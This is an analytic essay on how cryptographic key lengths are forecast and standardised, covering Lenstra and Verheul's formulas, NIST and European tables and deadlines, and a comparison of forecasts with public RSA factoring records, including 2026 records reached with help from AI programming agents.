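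Lenstra and Verheul's formulas do not include the assumption that secret work is ahead of public work. Their RSA sizes rest on published figures for the work one factorization took and for the rate of progress, so the margin has to cover any secret lead. At their rate, an agency whose factoring methods were ten years ahead would need about 100 times less work than the public, which would reduce security by nearly seven bits. A 2236-bit key would then meet the 1982 standard of difficulty only until 2021, between four and five years earlier than the table indicates.

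### Changing the starting year

Lenstra and Verheul expected disagreement about all their defaults, and they singled out 1982 as debatable. People had published designs for DES-breaking machines since 1977, and even in 1980 certain organisations could afford a $50 million machine. Lenstra and Verheul claimed only that DES had been adequate for business, not that it had been safe from governments. The 1982 date was too strict for some companies, which had gone on using DES into the late 1990s.

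A company that trusted DES until 1995, 13 years later than the default assumes, can substitute its own year. To choose a key for 2005, it subtracts those 13 years and uses the symmetric key size for 1992, which is 64 bits. The default for 2005 is 74 bits. By using ten fewer bits, the company accepts a key about a thousand times easier to break, although both sizes are based on the same forecast of computers and budgets.

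For RSA, the same change moves the date by only seven years, and the key shrinks from 1149 bits to 879. The adjustment is smaller because the starting year affects only how much computing an attacker should be unable to do. The forecast of better factoring methods begins in 1999 regardless of the user's view of DES.

The starting point also explains most of the disagreement with Blaze and colleagues. They recommended 90 bits for 2016, while Lenstra and Verheul's table gives 83 for that year and does not reach 90 until 2026. Their forecasts of progress over 20 years are nearly the same, at 14 bits for Blaze and colleagues and a little over 15 for Lenstra and Verheul. But Blaze and colleagues started from an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend, and Lenstra and Verheul from the commercial attackers of 1982. The different starting points already made a difference of eight bits by 1996.

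They were protecting against different people, so no data on processor speeds could show which of them was right. Because this choice has its own parameter, a user who disagrees with it can see how many bits of difference it makes and can change that one number without rebuilding the forecast.

### Lenstra's shorter version

In 2004 Lenstra, in *Key Lengths*, a chapter for a handbook on information security, replaced most of this with two rules. The cost of any fixed attack falls by half every 18 months. For factoring it falls by half every nine months, because better methods and cheaper hardware each contribute one halving in 18 months. Budget growth, whose effect he and Verheul had already called very small, is gone. The symmetric key for year y becomes

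56 + 2(y − 1982)/3 bits,

which a reader can work out in her head. It gives 68 bits for 2000 and, after rounding up, 86 for 2026. Leaving out the budgets thus lowers the figure for 2026 by about four bits, more than "very small" might suggest.

He also switched from counting operations to measuring an attack's cost in dollardays, the price of the attacker's equipment multiplied by the number of days it has to run. The 1980 machine for breaking DES cost $50 million and took two days, so the attack cost 100 million dollardays. Falling prices reduced that to 40 million by 1982, and he called a key adequate until a given year if breaking it in that year would still cost at least 40 million dollardays.

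Lenstra's standard of 40 million dollardays is equivalent to a $1 million machine running for 40 days, which a large company could certainly have paid for. Blaze and colleagues were willing to tolerate an attack on a 75-bit key by a $300 million machine running for 70 days, which is 21 billion dollardays, or about 500 times as much. Lenstra called his choice subjective and said that someone who thought DES was adequate until 1990 should replace the 40 million with one million.

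For RSA, Lenstra started from a proposed machine that would cost at most $1 million and factor a 1024-bit number within a year, or roughly 400 million dollardays (the machine's cost multiplied by the days it runs). Three years earlier, he and Verheul had thought special hardware unlikely to make a noticeable difference. Assuming the cost halved every nine months, it would fall to 40 million dollardays in two and a half years, so 1024-bit keys would be adequate until 2006. For longer keys he gave two sets of sizes, because it was unclear which variant of the number field sieve would be cheapest to run on large numbers.

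| Adequate until | Symmetric, 2001 | Symmetric, 2004 | RSA by operations, 2001 | RSA by cost, 2001 | RSA, 2004 (conservative) | RSA, 2004 (optimistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 78 | 75 | 1369 | 1056 | 1153 | 1112 |
| 2020 | 86 | 82 | 1881 | 1472 | 1569 | 1387 |
| 2030 | 93 | 88 | 2493 | 2016 | 2064 | 1698 |

The recommended RSA keys became much shorter, although Lenstra had not become more optimistic about factoring. His conservative sizes are close to those he and Verheul calculated in 2001 for users who preferred to compare attacks by cost. The two had estimated that a 2048-bit key would be adequate until 2022, based on the number of operations an attack needed, while Lenstra's estimate based on dollars was 2030.

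The practical reason for the newer version, according to Giry and Bulens, is that it is easier to grasp and leaves users with fewer parameters to manage. Lenstra also thought finer adjustments conveyed false precision, since only approximate values and growth rates matter. For symmetric keys, the details had stopped making a difference. By his formula, the 90-bit keys that Blaze and colleagues meant to last until 2016 would last until 2033, and 128-bit keys until 2090. He took the 2090 date to mean three decades of protection, probably more, and advised people simply to use 128 bits.

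He kept a separate rate for factoring methods because the case for expecting steady progress there is weaker. Chip makers plan their work around Moore's law, which helps make it come true, and nothing similar guides mathematical discovery. His only argument for projecting the old rate forward was that he saw no reason to expect the research community to change much. If the projection fails, RSA users have few substitutes, whereas users of a symmetric cipher can usually switch to another. He considered any prediction of security more than a few decades ahead wishful thinking, and called his RSA sizes "today's best estimates that may have to be revised tomorrow".

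## How standards bodies turned estimates into tables with expiry dates

Lenstra and Verheul's method gives a slightly longer key for each year, but nobody can replace software and equipment every year. Standards bodies therefore publish tables with a few strength levels, most of them good for a decade or more. They also have to decide what to do about people still using a level when it expires.

### NIST's three levels

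*Recommendation for key management, part 1* (Barker, Barker and colleagues, 2005) gave US federal agencies a schedule of minimum key strengths for protecting sensitive but unclassified data. Keys with 80 bits of strength would suffice until the end of 2010, and keys with 112 bits until the end of 2030. After that, agencies would need at least 128 bits. For RSA, this meant moving from 1024-bit keys to 2048 bits and then to 3072.

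NIST's security levels match the strengths of the ciphers it had approved rather than evenly spaced points on a forecast. Triple DES has 80 bits of strength with two keys and 112 with three, and AES has 128, 192 or 256.

In the 2020 edition, which Damien Giry summarises on the website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, the period for 112 bits still ended in 2030. The three higher levels shared the period "2019 - 2030 & beyond", so a reader could not tell how many more years a 256-bit key should last than a 128-bit one. In the December 2025 draft, Barker and Barker removed the years and referred readers to SP 800-131A, a separate NIST publication on transitions. This split lets NIST change a deadline without revising its strength estimates.

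### Subtracting the protection period

Under Barker and Barker's rule, users must subtract the time their data has to stay secret from the end date in the table. The result is the last date they can encrypt the data at that strength. The end dates were 2010 for 80-bit encryption and 2030 for 112-bit encryption, so a payroll file that had to stay secret for three years could be encrypted with 80 bits until the end of 2007 and with 112 bits until the end of 2027. If a clinic encrypted a psychiatric record in 2005 that had to stay secret for thirty years, the record needed protection until 2035, so the clinic had to use 128 bits immediately. The last year to encrypt such a record with 112 bits was 2000, five years before the table came out.

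NIST also limits how long a single key should be used. According to Giry's summary, a sender should encrypt with the same symmetric key for at most two years, and the recipient may continue decrypting with it for up to three more. A private key for signing documents should last one to three years. Changing keys limits how much a thief can read with a stolen one, but it doesn't protect messages an eavesdropper has already copied.

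### How much margin the steps contain

Having only a few levels forces most users to round up. Lenstra and Verheul's formula calls for a 90-bit symmetric key in 2026, but the weakest general-purpose cipher that NIST still accepts for new data is AES with 128 bits. The extra 38 bits make an attacker's search about 275 billion times as long. This margin comes from the gap between standard sizes and required no forecast.

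The end dates can add to the margin or reduce it. The table below compares NIST's original dates with the last year in which the same key would be adequate under two published formulas. The symmetric dates come from putting 80 and 112 bits into the formulas.

| Strength | NIST's end date | Symmetric key, Lenstra and Verheul | Symmetric key, Lenstra | RSA key | RSA, Lenstra and Verheul | RSA, Lenstra |
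|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 2010 | 2013 | 2018 | 1024 bits | 2002 | 2006 |
| 112 bits | 2030 | 2055 | 2066 | 2048 bits | 2022 | 2030 |

NIST retired 80-bit symmetric keys three to eight years earlier than the formulas required, but it planned to keep 1024-bit RSA four to eight years longer than they allowed. At the 112-bit level, symmetric keys have a margin of at least 25 years, while RSA keys have none. The two differ mainly because NIST rates a 1024-bit RSA key several bits stronger than Lenstra and Verheul do. Setting a single date for both kinds of key therefore requires an accurate conversion between their strengths.

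An RSA key may still resist attack after the date the formulas give for it. But if Lenstra and Verheul's forecast was right, users of 1024-bit keys in 2010 had a smaller security margin than users of DES in 1982, and NIST's table did not show this.

### Who decides, and how far ahead

Giry's website uses Lenstra and Verheul's formulas to calculate a key length for whatever year the user enters. It can only reproduce the standards bodies' tables, because those bodies do not publish a formula that yields the dates.

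| Body | Edition | RSA key sizes and periods | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 2020 | 2048 bits until 2030, 3072 or more after that | agency judgement, after public comment |
| ECRYPT | 2018 | 3072 bits for at least ten years, 15,360 for thirty to fifty | researchers' summary of other recommendations |
| BSI (Germany) | 2020 | 2000 bits until 2022, 3000 until 2026 | agency judgement |
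| ANSSI (France) | 2014 | 2048 bits until 2030, 3072 after that | agency judgement |
| Lenstra and Verheul | 2001 | a different size for each year | published formula |

Smart and Thomé write that determining key sizes is "not an exact science". In practice, they say, it requires a stable understanding of the best attack, good estimates of how that attack's running time and memory use grow, and some measurements from large computations. These help estimate how strong a key is today. To set an expiry year, someone must also forecast what attackers will be able to do, and the official tables do not show how their makers did this.

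ECRYPT, a series of European research projects, specified how many years each security level should last instead of giving calendar dates. It recommended 128 bits for near-term security of at least ten years and 256 bits for long-term security of thirty to fifty years, and it advised against 80 bits in any new system. It had no 112-bit level, so in 2018 it was already recommending the 128-bit strength that NIST planned to require from 2031.

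The long-term level is much stronger than forecasts of faster computers alone would justify. Going from 128 to 256 bits adds enough strength to offset about 167 years of progress at Lenstra and Verheul's rate, but ECRYPT promises only a few decades of protection. The rest is a margin against surprises. One possible surprise is Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that could in theory find a 256-bit key in about 2^128 steps. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, expect the advantage to be smaller in practice, because the full speedup requires running the steps one after another, whereas attackers split the work among many machines.

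A period of "at least ten years" also starts to run out once it is published. Giry's site counts from 2018, so in 2026 it shows ECRYPT's near-term level as covering 2026 to 2028. A user who reads "near term" as ten years from today would expect protection until 2036, which ECRYPT did not promise.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) revises its guideline every year and looks only about seven years ahead, so the 2020 edition stopped at 2026. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, revises less often, looks further ahead, and separates rules from recommendations. In 2014 its rule allowed 2048-bit RSA keys for use until 2030, but it recommended at least 3072 bits even for that period. Publishing both showed users how far the agency's advice exceeded its minimum.

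### Acceptable, deprecated, disallowed

NIST first published SP 800-131A in 2011 and revised it in 2015 and 2019. The draft that Barker and Roginsky wrote for the next revision defines four labels:

- **Acceptable**: users may rely on the method, provided they follow the guidance that goes with it.
- **Deprecated**: users may still rely on it, but there is some security risk. The owner of the data must examine the risk and decide whether to take it.
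- **Disallowed**: users may no longer rely on it for the stated purpose, such as encrypting new data.
- **Legacy use**: users may apply it only to data that already has its protection, for example to decrypt an old file.

Deprecation replaces a single expiry date with a period in which the data's owner, rather than NIST, decides whether the risk of using a method is acceptable. Barker and Roginsky note that this risk grows over time, and that an owner who finds it unacceptable must treat the method as disallowed.

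Legacy use is harder to manage. Forbidding people to decrypt old files would not protect the contents, because an eavesdropper can still attack his own copy. Barker and Roginsky recommend telling the user that the data is no longer confidential and replacing any secrets it contained, such as passwords.

A digital signature is a code made with a private key that lets others check who signed a document and whether anyone has altered it. Someone who breaks the key can forge a signature and backdate it. Software should therefore generally distrust signatures made with a disallowed method, even if they pass the mathematical check. Barker and Roginsky allow a possible exception where other evidence, such as a well-protected log file, shows that the signature was made before the method was disallowed.

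### What happened to 1024-bit RSA

Under the 2005 plan, agencies would stop using 1024-bit keys for new data at the end of 2010. In January 2011, the month after that deadline, NIST published a new schedule in *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011). *Transitions* deprecated the keys until the end of 2013 and after that disallowed them for new signatures and for setting up encryption keys.

The three-year delay seems to have been meant for users who had not yet replaced their systems, and who could keep using them at their own risk. Slower progress than forecast by attackers does not explain it. Smart and Thomé list a 768-bit number factored in December 2009, and by Lenstra's rule that the cost of factoring halves every nine months, the cost of breaking a 1024-bit key fell to a sixteenth over the three additional years.

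The general deadline did not move again, and by 2020 NIST allowed 1024-bit keys only for legacy use. The 2013 deadline was seven to eleven years after the dates from the published formulas.

### Triple DES ended early

The two-key version of triple DES was also due to end in 2010 because it had 80 bits of strength. NIST let agencies keep encrypting with it until the end of 2015, but limited how much data they could encrypt with one key. So two methods on the same row of the table, with the same strength and original deadline, ended two years apart.

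Three-key Triple DES has 112 bits of strength, which should have lasted until 2030. In 2019 NIST deprecated it and set the end of 2023 as the last date for encrypting anything new, seven years before that strength level was due to expire. Barker and Roginsky list it as disallowed for encryption, with decryption allowed as legacy use. Its keys were long enough, but it encrypts data in small, 64-bit blocks. In 2016 researchers showed that an attacker who collects enough traffic encrypted with one key can use repeated blocks to recover parts of the original data.

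The date attached to a strength level is therefore the latest that a method should last if nobody finds another flaw in it. SHA-1, a hash function that reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint, is an even clearer example. The 2020 edition that Giry summarises rated it at less than 80 bits for digital signatures, which fail if an attacker can find two messages with the same fingerprint. It rated SHA-1 at 128 bits for some other purposes where that attack does not matter. Barker and Roginsky's 2024 draft proposes ending the use of SHA-1 for all new protection after 2030.

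### How the 2030 deadline became 2035

The next general deadline was 1 January 2031, for the move from 112 to 128 bits. Barker and Roginsky kept that deadline for symmetric ciphers and hash functions but softened it for public-key methods, so that after 2030 NIST would deprecate 2048-bit RSA instead of disallowing it.

Barker and Roginsky explained that NIST had just finished its first general-purpose standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. An agency that switched to 3072-bit RSA in 2031 would soon have to switch again. They preferred that agencies switch only once, and thought 2048-bit RSA was in no imminent danger. They added that NIST would still require the move to 128-bit security if attacks on the 112-bit methods became viable, and that prudent users should consider making that move as originally planned.

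*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a NIST draft also known as IR 8547, proposed deprecating public-key methods with 112 bits of strength after 2030. After 2035, NIST would disallow all public-key methods that a quantum computer could break, however long their keys. The 2035 date is a policy target, not an estimate of when someone will build a capable quantum computer. It comes from a presidential memorandum that called for removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by then.

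Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) completed the report in October 2026, and the 2035 date stayed the same. But Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic curve methods after 2030 at all approved key sizes. In the draft, 3072-bit RSA would have remained acceptable until 2035. The final version gives a 15,360-bit RSA key the same dates as a 2048-bit one, because a longer key offers little extra protection against a quantum computer.

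The five years between deprecation and disallowance are meant to give lower-risk systems and older technology more time, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). An executive order of June 2026 gives the most important federal systems less time. They must use post-quantum methods for setting up keys by the end of 2030, when RSA becomes only deprecated elsewhere, and for signatures by the end of 2031.

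### How slow migration uses up the margin

Moody and colleagues estimate that full adoption of a new cryptographic standard has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Companies have to build the standard into products, and customers have to buy those products and connect them to their other systems. NIST issued its post-quantum standards in August 2024, so the same pace would bring full adoption between 2034 and 2044. The 2035 deadline is therefore realistic only if this migration, which Moody and colleagues call unprecedented in scale, is also one of the fastest.

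There is little sign of that yet. In October 2026, EconoTimes reports, the US Government Accountability Office found that none of 24 major federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined. They lacked expertise, complete inventories of their systems, processes for funding the work, and plans for testing the new methods. NIST itself says the federal deadlines "leave little margin" (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

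*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) gives an earlier example. The US government told agencies to adopt DNSSEC, a system for signing the Internet's address records, by December 2009. Agencies had guidance, a pilot project to practise on, and a deadline for submitting their plans. Nearly 17 years later, NIST can still find federal domains without signatures. Hurst also points out that equipment bought today may run for another twenty years, and that changing the algorithm on some devices may require replacing the circuit board.

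An early deadline provides a safety margin only if people meet it. In 2005 NIST gave agencies 25 years to move beyond 2048-bit RSA, and it has now allowed most systems five more years. At Lenstra's rate, the cost of factoring falls by a factor of about 100 in five years, a loss of nearly seven bits of security. That loss may well be acceptable, since 2048 bits were adequate until 2030 by his formula and the keys will not suddenly fail then. But that judgment assumes that progress matches the forecast, and in December 2026 NIST (2026) was already calling for projections to be re-evaluated because of rapid advances in AI and quantum computing.

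Agencies have even less time to protect long-lived secrets. If 2035 is the last year in which RSA can be trusted, then by NIST's rule nobody should have used it after 2025 for data that must stay secret for ten years. Yet the general timetable lets agencies keep using it until 2035, at their own risk after 2030. Coker reports that NIST advises agencies to move their most sensitive and longest-lived data first. If an agency still uses RSA to protect a thirty-year secret in 2034, an eavesdropper who copies the encrypted data that year will have until 2064 to break the key.

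## How the forecasts compare with the keys broken since

The dates in these tables depend on how quickly attackers improve. People have been breaking keys in public since the 1990s, so there is now a record to check the forecasts against. Forecasters made two kinds of claim, and each has to be checked against the record differently.

A forecaster can claim that a key will be adequate until 2002, or that somebody will break it in 2018. Lenstra and Verheul made only the first kind of claim. A public break of a 1024-bit key in 2001 would have contradicted it, but a break in 2026, or none at all, would not. Brent and Silverman predicted the year of the break, so an earlier or later break would prove them wrong.

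### Forty quadrillion years

The most famous forecast about RSA is also the least accurate. In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced the method in his *Scientific American* column, where its inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best methods and fastest computers of the day. Lenstra and three colleagues announced the factors in April 1994, after some 600 volunteers had lent them computer time for eight months.

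Seventeen years of progress cannot explain an error of that size. Lenstra and Verheul put the work at no more than 5,000 Mips Years. Rivest's estimate would amount to 40 quadrillion Mips Years, or eight trillion times their figure, even if he had imagined a computer no faster than a VAX. At the rate of progress Lenstra and Verheul assumed, better factoring methods would have reduced the work by a factor of only about 2,600 over the seventeen years.

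The estimate of 40 quadrillion years to factor a 129-digit number also disagreed with the inventors' own 1978 paper, which gave 74 years for a 100-digit number and 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit one, on a computer doing a million steps a second. The time for a 129-digit number should have fallen between those figures, so the estimate looks more like an arithmetic error than a forecast that later discoveries overturned.

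### The public breaks of DES

In 1997 volunteers on the Internet took about four months to find a 56-bit DES key. A year earlier, Blaze and colleagues had called a key of that length infeasible to break for anyone relying on borrowed computer time. They had considered one hacker with access to some idle machines, and their table had no row for thousands of strangers working together. Lenstra and Verheul concluded that anyone analysing security has to keep track of the whole Internet's computing power.

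The Electronic Frontier Foundation's $130,000 machine followed in 1998. Blaze and colleagues had overestimated this attacker. Their figures for custom chips imply that a machine at that price would need about seven hours per key in 1995 and less than two by 1998. The real machine needed 112 hours, about 60 times as long as forecast, which is a difference of six bits.

Lenstra and Verheul's method assumes by default that a company stopped trusting DES in 1982, 15 years before anyone publicly broke it.

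### The factoring record

The next table compares the largest publicly factored RSA-type numbers with Lenstra and Verheul's recommendations. "Adequate until" is the last year for which they considered a key of that size long enough, and the gap is the number of years from then until the public factorization. A core-year is one processor core running for a year. A GPU-year is the same for a graphics processing unit, a chip that performs many calculations at once.

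| Size in bits | Factored | Effort | Adequate until | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 429 (RSA-129) | April 1994 | at most 5,000 Mips Years | 1982 | 12 |
| 512 | August 1999 | under 10,000 Mips Years | 1986 | 13 |
| 768 | December 2009 | almost 2,000 core-years | 1994 | 15 |
| 829 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years | 1996 | 24 |
| 862 | 3 September 2026 | about 13 GPU-years | 1997 | 29 |
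| 896 | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | 1998 | 28 |

Lenstra and Verheul list only even years before 2001, so the 1997 date is interpolated. The 1986 date is their own reading, although their figure for that year is 513 bits. The effort for the 829-bit number comes from Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), and its date comes from Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), an entry in an online collection of prime numbers. The table leaves out numbers of special form, which are much easier to factor, such as a 773-bit number factored in 2000.

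The gap between the forecasts and the public record for breaking keys has more than doubled since 1999. In those 27 years, the record advanced only from a key size rated adequate until 1986 to one rated adequate until 1998.

Some of the gap is deliberate. Lenstra and Verheul used the 1999 factorization as their starting point, so the 13-year gap for 512 bits follows from their definition of an adequate key. If methods, prices and budgets had developed as forecast, and public teams had kept pace, every later gap would also have been about 13 years. The additional 15 years or so measure how far the public record has fallen behind the forecast.

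### Three predicted dates for each break

Lenstra and Verheul never forecast public breaks, but adding 13 years to each "adequate until" date in their table gives a rough forecast to compare with those of Brent and Silverman. Brent's trend line of 2000 gives the year of a break as 1928.6 plus 13.24 times the cube root of the number's length in decimal digits. Silverman's dates come from his straight line.

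| Size in bits | Adequate date plus 13 years | Brent | Silverman | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2007 | 2010 | 2019 | 2009 |
| 829 | 2009 | 2012 | 2023 | 2020 |
| 862 | 2010 | 2013 | 2025 | 2026 |
| 896 | 2011 | 2014 | 2028 | 2026 |
| 1024 | 2015 | 2018 | 2037 | not by early December 2026 |

Brent's forecast for 768 bits was almost exactly right. By the end of 2009 his line had fitted the record for a decade, and the team that factored the 768-bit number expected progress to continue at much the same rate. They estimated that a 1024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder to factor. The 768-bit number had been several thousand times harder than the 512-bit number factored ten years earlier, so they thought an academic effort like theirs could reach 1024 bits within another decade. That did not happen, and later records fell behind Brent's forecast, by eight years for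 829 bits and 13 years for 862 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors the record, still listed it as 896 bits on 1 December.

Silverman's error was more dangerous. He predicted that 768-bit keys would be factored ten years later than they were, so anyone who relied on his forecast would have trusted them long after a public team could break them. Yet his dates for the last three records are all within three years of the actual dates. The evidence clearly favoured Brent in 2010 but Silverman by 2026, so ten years of good results evidently did not show who had the right model.

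### Why the record slowed

For a hobby project described in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority*, McPherrin (2026) used his desktop computer to factor a 512-bit key that the Netscape browser had trusted in 1999. This took 32 hours. The 512-bit number factored in 1999 had taken the equivalent of 20 years on one PC, so an attacker with a single machine had become about 5,500 times as fast.

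Lenstra and Verheul expected far more progress. At their default rates, 27 years should have improved both factoring methods and computing power per dollar by a factor of 262,000, for a combined factor of 69 billion. The improvement McPherrin measured is smaller than either factor alone. Adjusting for the price of his computer would reduce it further, since it surely cost more than the $100 they assumed for a stripped-down PC.

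The factor of 5,500 can be roughly divided between hardware and methods. McPherrin's processor has 16 cores, each with a clock about seven and a half times as fast as the old PC's, so it runs about 120 times as many cycles a second. That leaves a factor of 45 for everything else, including processors that do more in each cycle. Methods and software therefore became at most 45 times better for a number of this size, doubling in effectiveness about every five years instead of every 18 months. They may have improved more for larger numbers, because some techniques only help at greater lengths.

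However, the larger records also suggest slow progress. An 829-bit number should take six times as much work as a 768-bit one, according to the formula for the sieve's running time, but the 2020 team used only about 1.35 times as many core-years as the 2009 team. Faster cores and better methods together had therefore cut the core-years needed by a factor of about four and a half in ten years. Lenstra and Verheul expected better methods alone to cut the work by a factor of about 100 in that time.

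Their forecast assumed that the discoveries of the 1970s and 1980s would continue. They based it on fifteen developments, including several entirely new methods, each faster than the one before for large numbers. The number field sieve was the last of these. Every record in the table since 1999 used it, and improvements since then have been refinements.

Lenstra's 2004 forecast in dollars was even further off. By his figures, the cost of factoring a 1024-bit number should have fallen from 400 million dollardays to less than one by now, so a computer worth a dollar could do it in a day. But factoring an 862-bit number, which takes about a seventy-eighth of the work, cost an estimated $414,000 in computing time this year. He expected costs to fall too quickly, and his starting figure was also doubtful because it was based on a machine that had been designed but not built.

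People were also not trying very hard to factor the challenge numbers. The company that published them stopped paying prizes more than a decade ago, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor the 829-bit number, told the magazine that the 862-bit one should take about three times as much computing. He called it "certainly feasible", though "not exactly low-hanging fruit". But few people have several hundred thousand dollars to spend on factoring a number that protects nothing, and it remained unfactored for more than six years after his team's success.

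Public factoring efforts were modest even in the 1990s. The volunteers who searched for a DES key in 1997 used about 50 times as many Mips Years as the team that factored the 512-bit number two years later. The long pause in new factoring records after 2020 supports Silverman's suspicion that the record depends on how much effort the public makes.

### What AI agents contributed in 2026

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, ended that pause in September by factoring RSA-260. He used Devin, the company's AI programming agent, to help adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, tune it, and organise the computation. The work took about 4,900 GPU-days over two weeks, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's report on the Czech site Root.cz. Lu estimated that the sieving cost a tenth as much as with the best publicly known software.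 He stressed that he had found no new mathematical attack on RSA.

If we apply Thomé's factor of three, the same job would have taken about 8,100 core-years on 2020 processors, so each GPU replaced roughly 600 cores.

Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number 16 days later. In *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), he credits the AI model Claude as his partner. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That would cost about $925,000 at Lu's price per GPU-day, but Weis used GPUs that would otherwise have stood idle. The formula for the sieve implies 2.6 times as much work as for Lu's number, and Weis used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu, so the formula still worked well over a short range of key lengths.

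It is hard to tell how much the agents contributed, because nobody has published a comparison with human programmers doing the same work on the same chips. GPUs had been on sale for many years and the software was free for anyone to adapt, but nobody seems to have been willing to do a great deal of specialised programming for little reward until the agents made that labour cheaper. If so, the agents removed one cause of the slowdown without improving the underlying mathematics.

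This is also the part of the record that most resembles elicitation in AI. The method was already public and the key had not changed, yet the computation needed for the main stage fell tenfold when someone put in more effort. Extending the trend from 2009 to 2020 would not have predicted this drop.

Judging by the two factorizations, an organisation with a large budget could now break a 1024-bit key. By the formula, this would take about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, or 900 GPU-years. At Lu's price that would cost about $28 million, and possibly more because the matrix stage is hard to spread over many machines. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that own data centres full of GPUs.

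In November, Google DeepMind further reduced the computing needed to attack 1024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that its agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor these keys with less computing and also reduced the computing needed to forge signatures made with them. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, mentions a 3.5-fold saving in computing. That is a little under two bits of security, or between two and three years of progress at the rate Lenstra and Verheul expected methods to improve.

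Forging an RSA signature does not always require factoring. In September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported that researchers had forged signatures without recovering the key. The attack is practical against 1024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer ones in some uses. Lenstra and Verheul's table covers only factoring, so it does not account for such attacks.

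Keys of 2048 bits are still far from being broken. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that breaking one would take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring Lu's number. *Is RSA broken?* uses a different version of the calculation and gives a factor of 35 billion over the 896-bit record. How soon attackers could close that gap depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. They would gain a factor of 35 billion in about 26 years at Lenstra and Verheul's rates, but would need about 76 years at the rate implied by McPherrin's desktop. A better factoring method than the number field sieve could make both timelines irrelevant.

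### Attackers who do not publish

All of this evidence comes from publicly announced results. Lenstra and Verheul thought it naive to believe that the 512-bit factorization of 1999 was the first, and an intelligence agency that had factored a 1024-bit number in 2015 would have had good reason to keep it secret. The widening gap may therefore show only that public efforts fell behind the forecasts, while secret attackers kept up with them.

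The causes of the slowdown don't all apply equally to such attackers. An agency doesn't need prizes or fame to want to break other people's keys. It can build special machines, but it faces the same physical limits as commercial chip makers, so slower hardware progress probably affects it too. Outsiders can't tell whether it has better methods.

For 1024-bit keys the objection seems to me decisive on cost alone, without any secret method.

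Breaking one such key would cost about $28 million, less than a tenth of the $300 million that Blaze and colleagues thought an intelligence agency might spend on a single machine. McPherrin knows of nobody who has factored a number of that size, but also considers it possible for a government.

To break 2048-bit keys, the agency would need a much larger lead. Breaking one takes about a billion times as much work as breaking a 1024-bit key. With $300 million to spend, the agency would need methods roughly 100 million times better than the public ones. At the rate of progress Lenstra and Verheul assumed for methods, that is a lead of 40 years. A steady lead that long is hard to believe, but an unpublished discovery could provide the same advantage at once.

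Rumours of such a discovery spread in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on reports that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor numbers in polynomial time, in which case longer keys would add little protection. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, explained that these papers prove how long the existing sieve takes without relying on unproven assumptions. They offer no faster attack, and he saw no change to the basis for recommended key lengths.

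A week later, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, notes that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The announcement doesn't indicate that RSA is affected. But Lenstra and Verheul assumed that unpublished work is ahead of the public record with only hints and an anecdote as support, and governments have now confirmed this for some of the cryptography in use.

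## Breaks that longer keys did not prevent

Lenstra and Verheul allowed for better factoring methods by recommending longer keys, and judging by publicly known results, that allowance has been more than enough so far. Extra length works because a typical improvement divides the attacker's work by some factor, and a longer key multiplies it back up. But a few discoveries have changed how quickly the work grows with key length, and after one of those, extra length adds very little security.

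Suppose the best attack on an n-bit key takes 2^n operations, and then somebody finds one that takes n^3. No one could break a 128-bit key with the old attack, but the new one takes about two million operations, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. Doubling the key to 256 bits would have squared the work of the old attack, but it multiplies the work of the new one by only eight.

### Knapsacks and SIKE

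Lenstra and Verheul's example of a sudden break was the knapsack systems, the first of which Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978. Its public key is a list of large numbers, and the sender encrypts a message as the sum of some of them. Finding which numbers were added is very hard for an arbitrary list, but the key's owner creates this list by disguising an easy one, and can undo the disguise. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who broke the system. Adi Shamir did it in 1982, with an attack whose running time grows so slowly that longer lists helped little. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a version with repeated disguises. In 1984 Ernest Brickell broke one with forty layers of disguise in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

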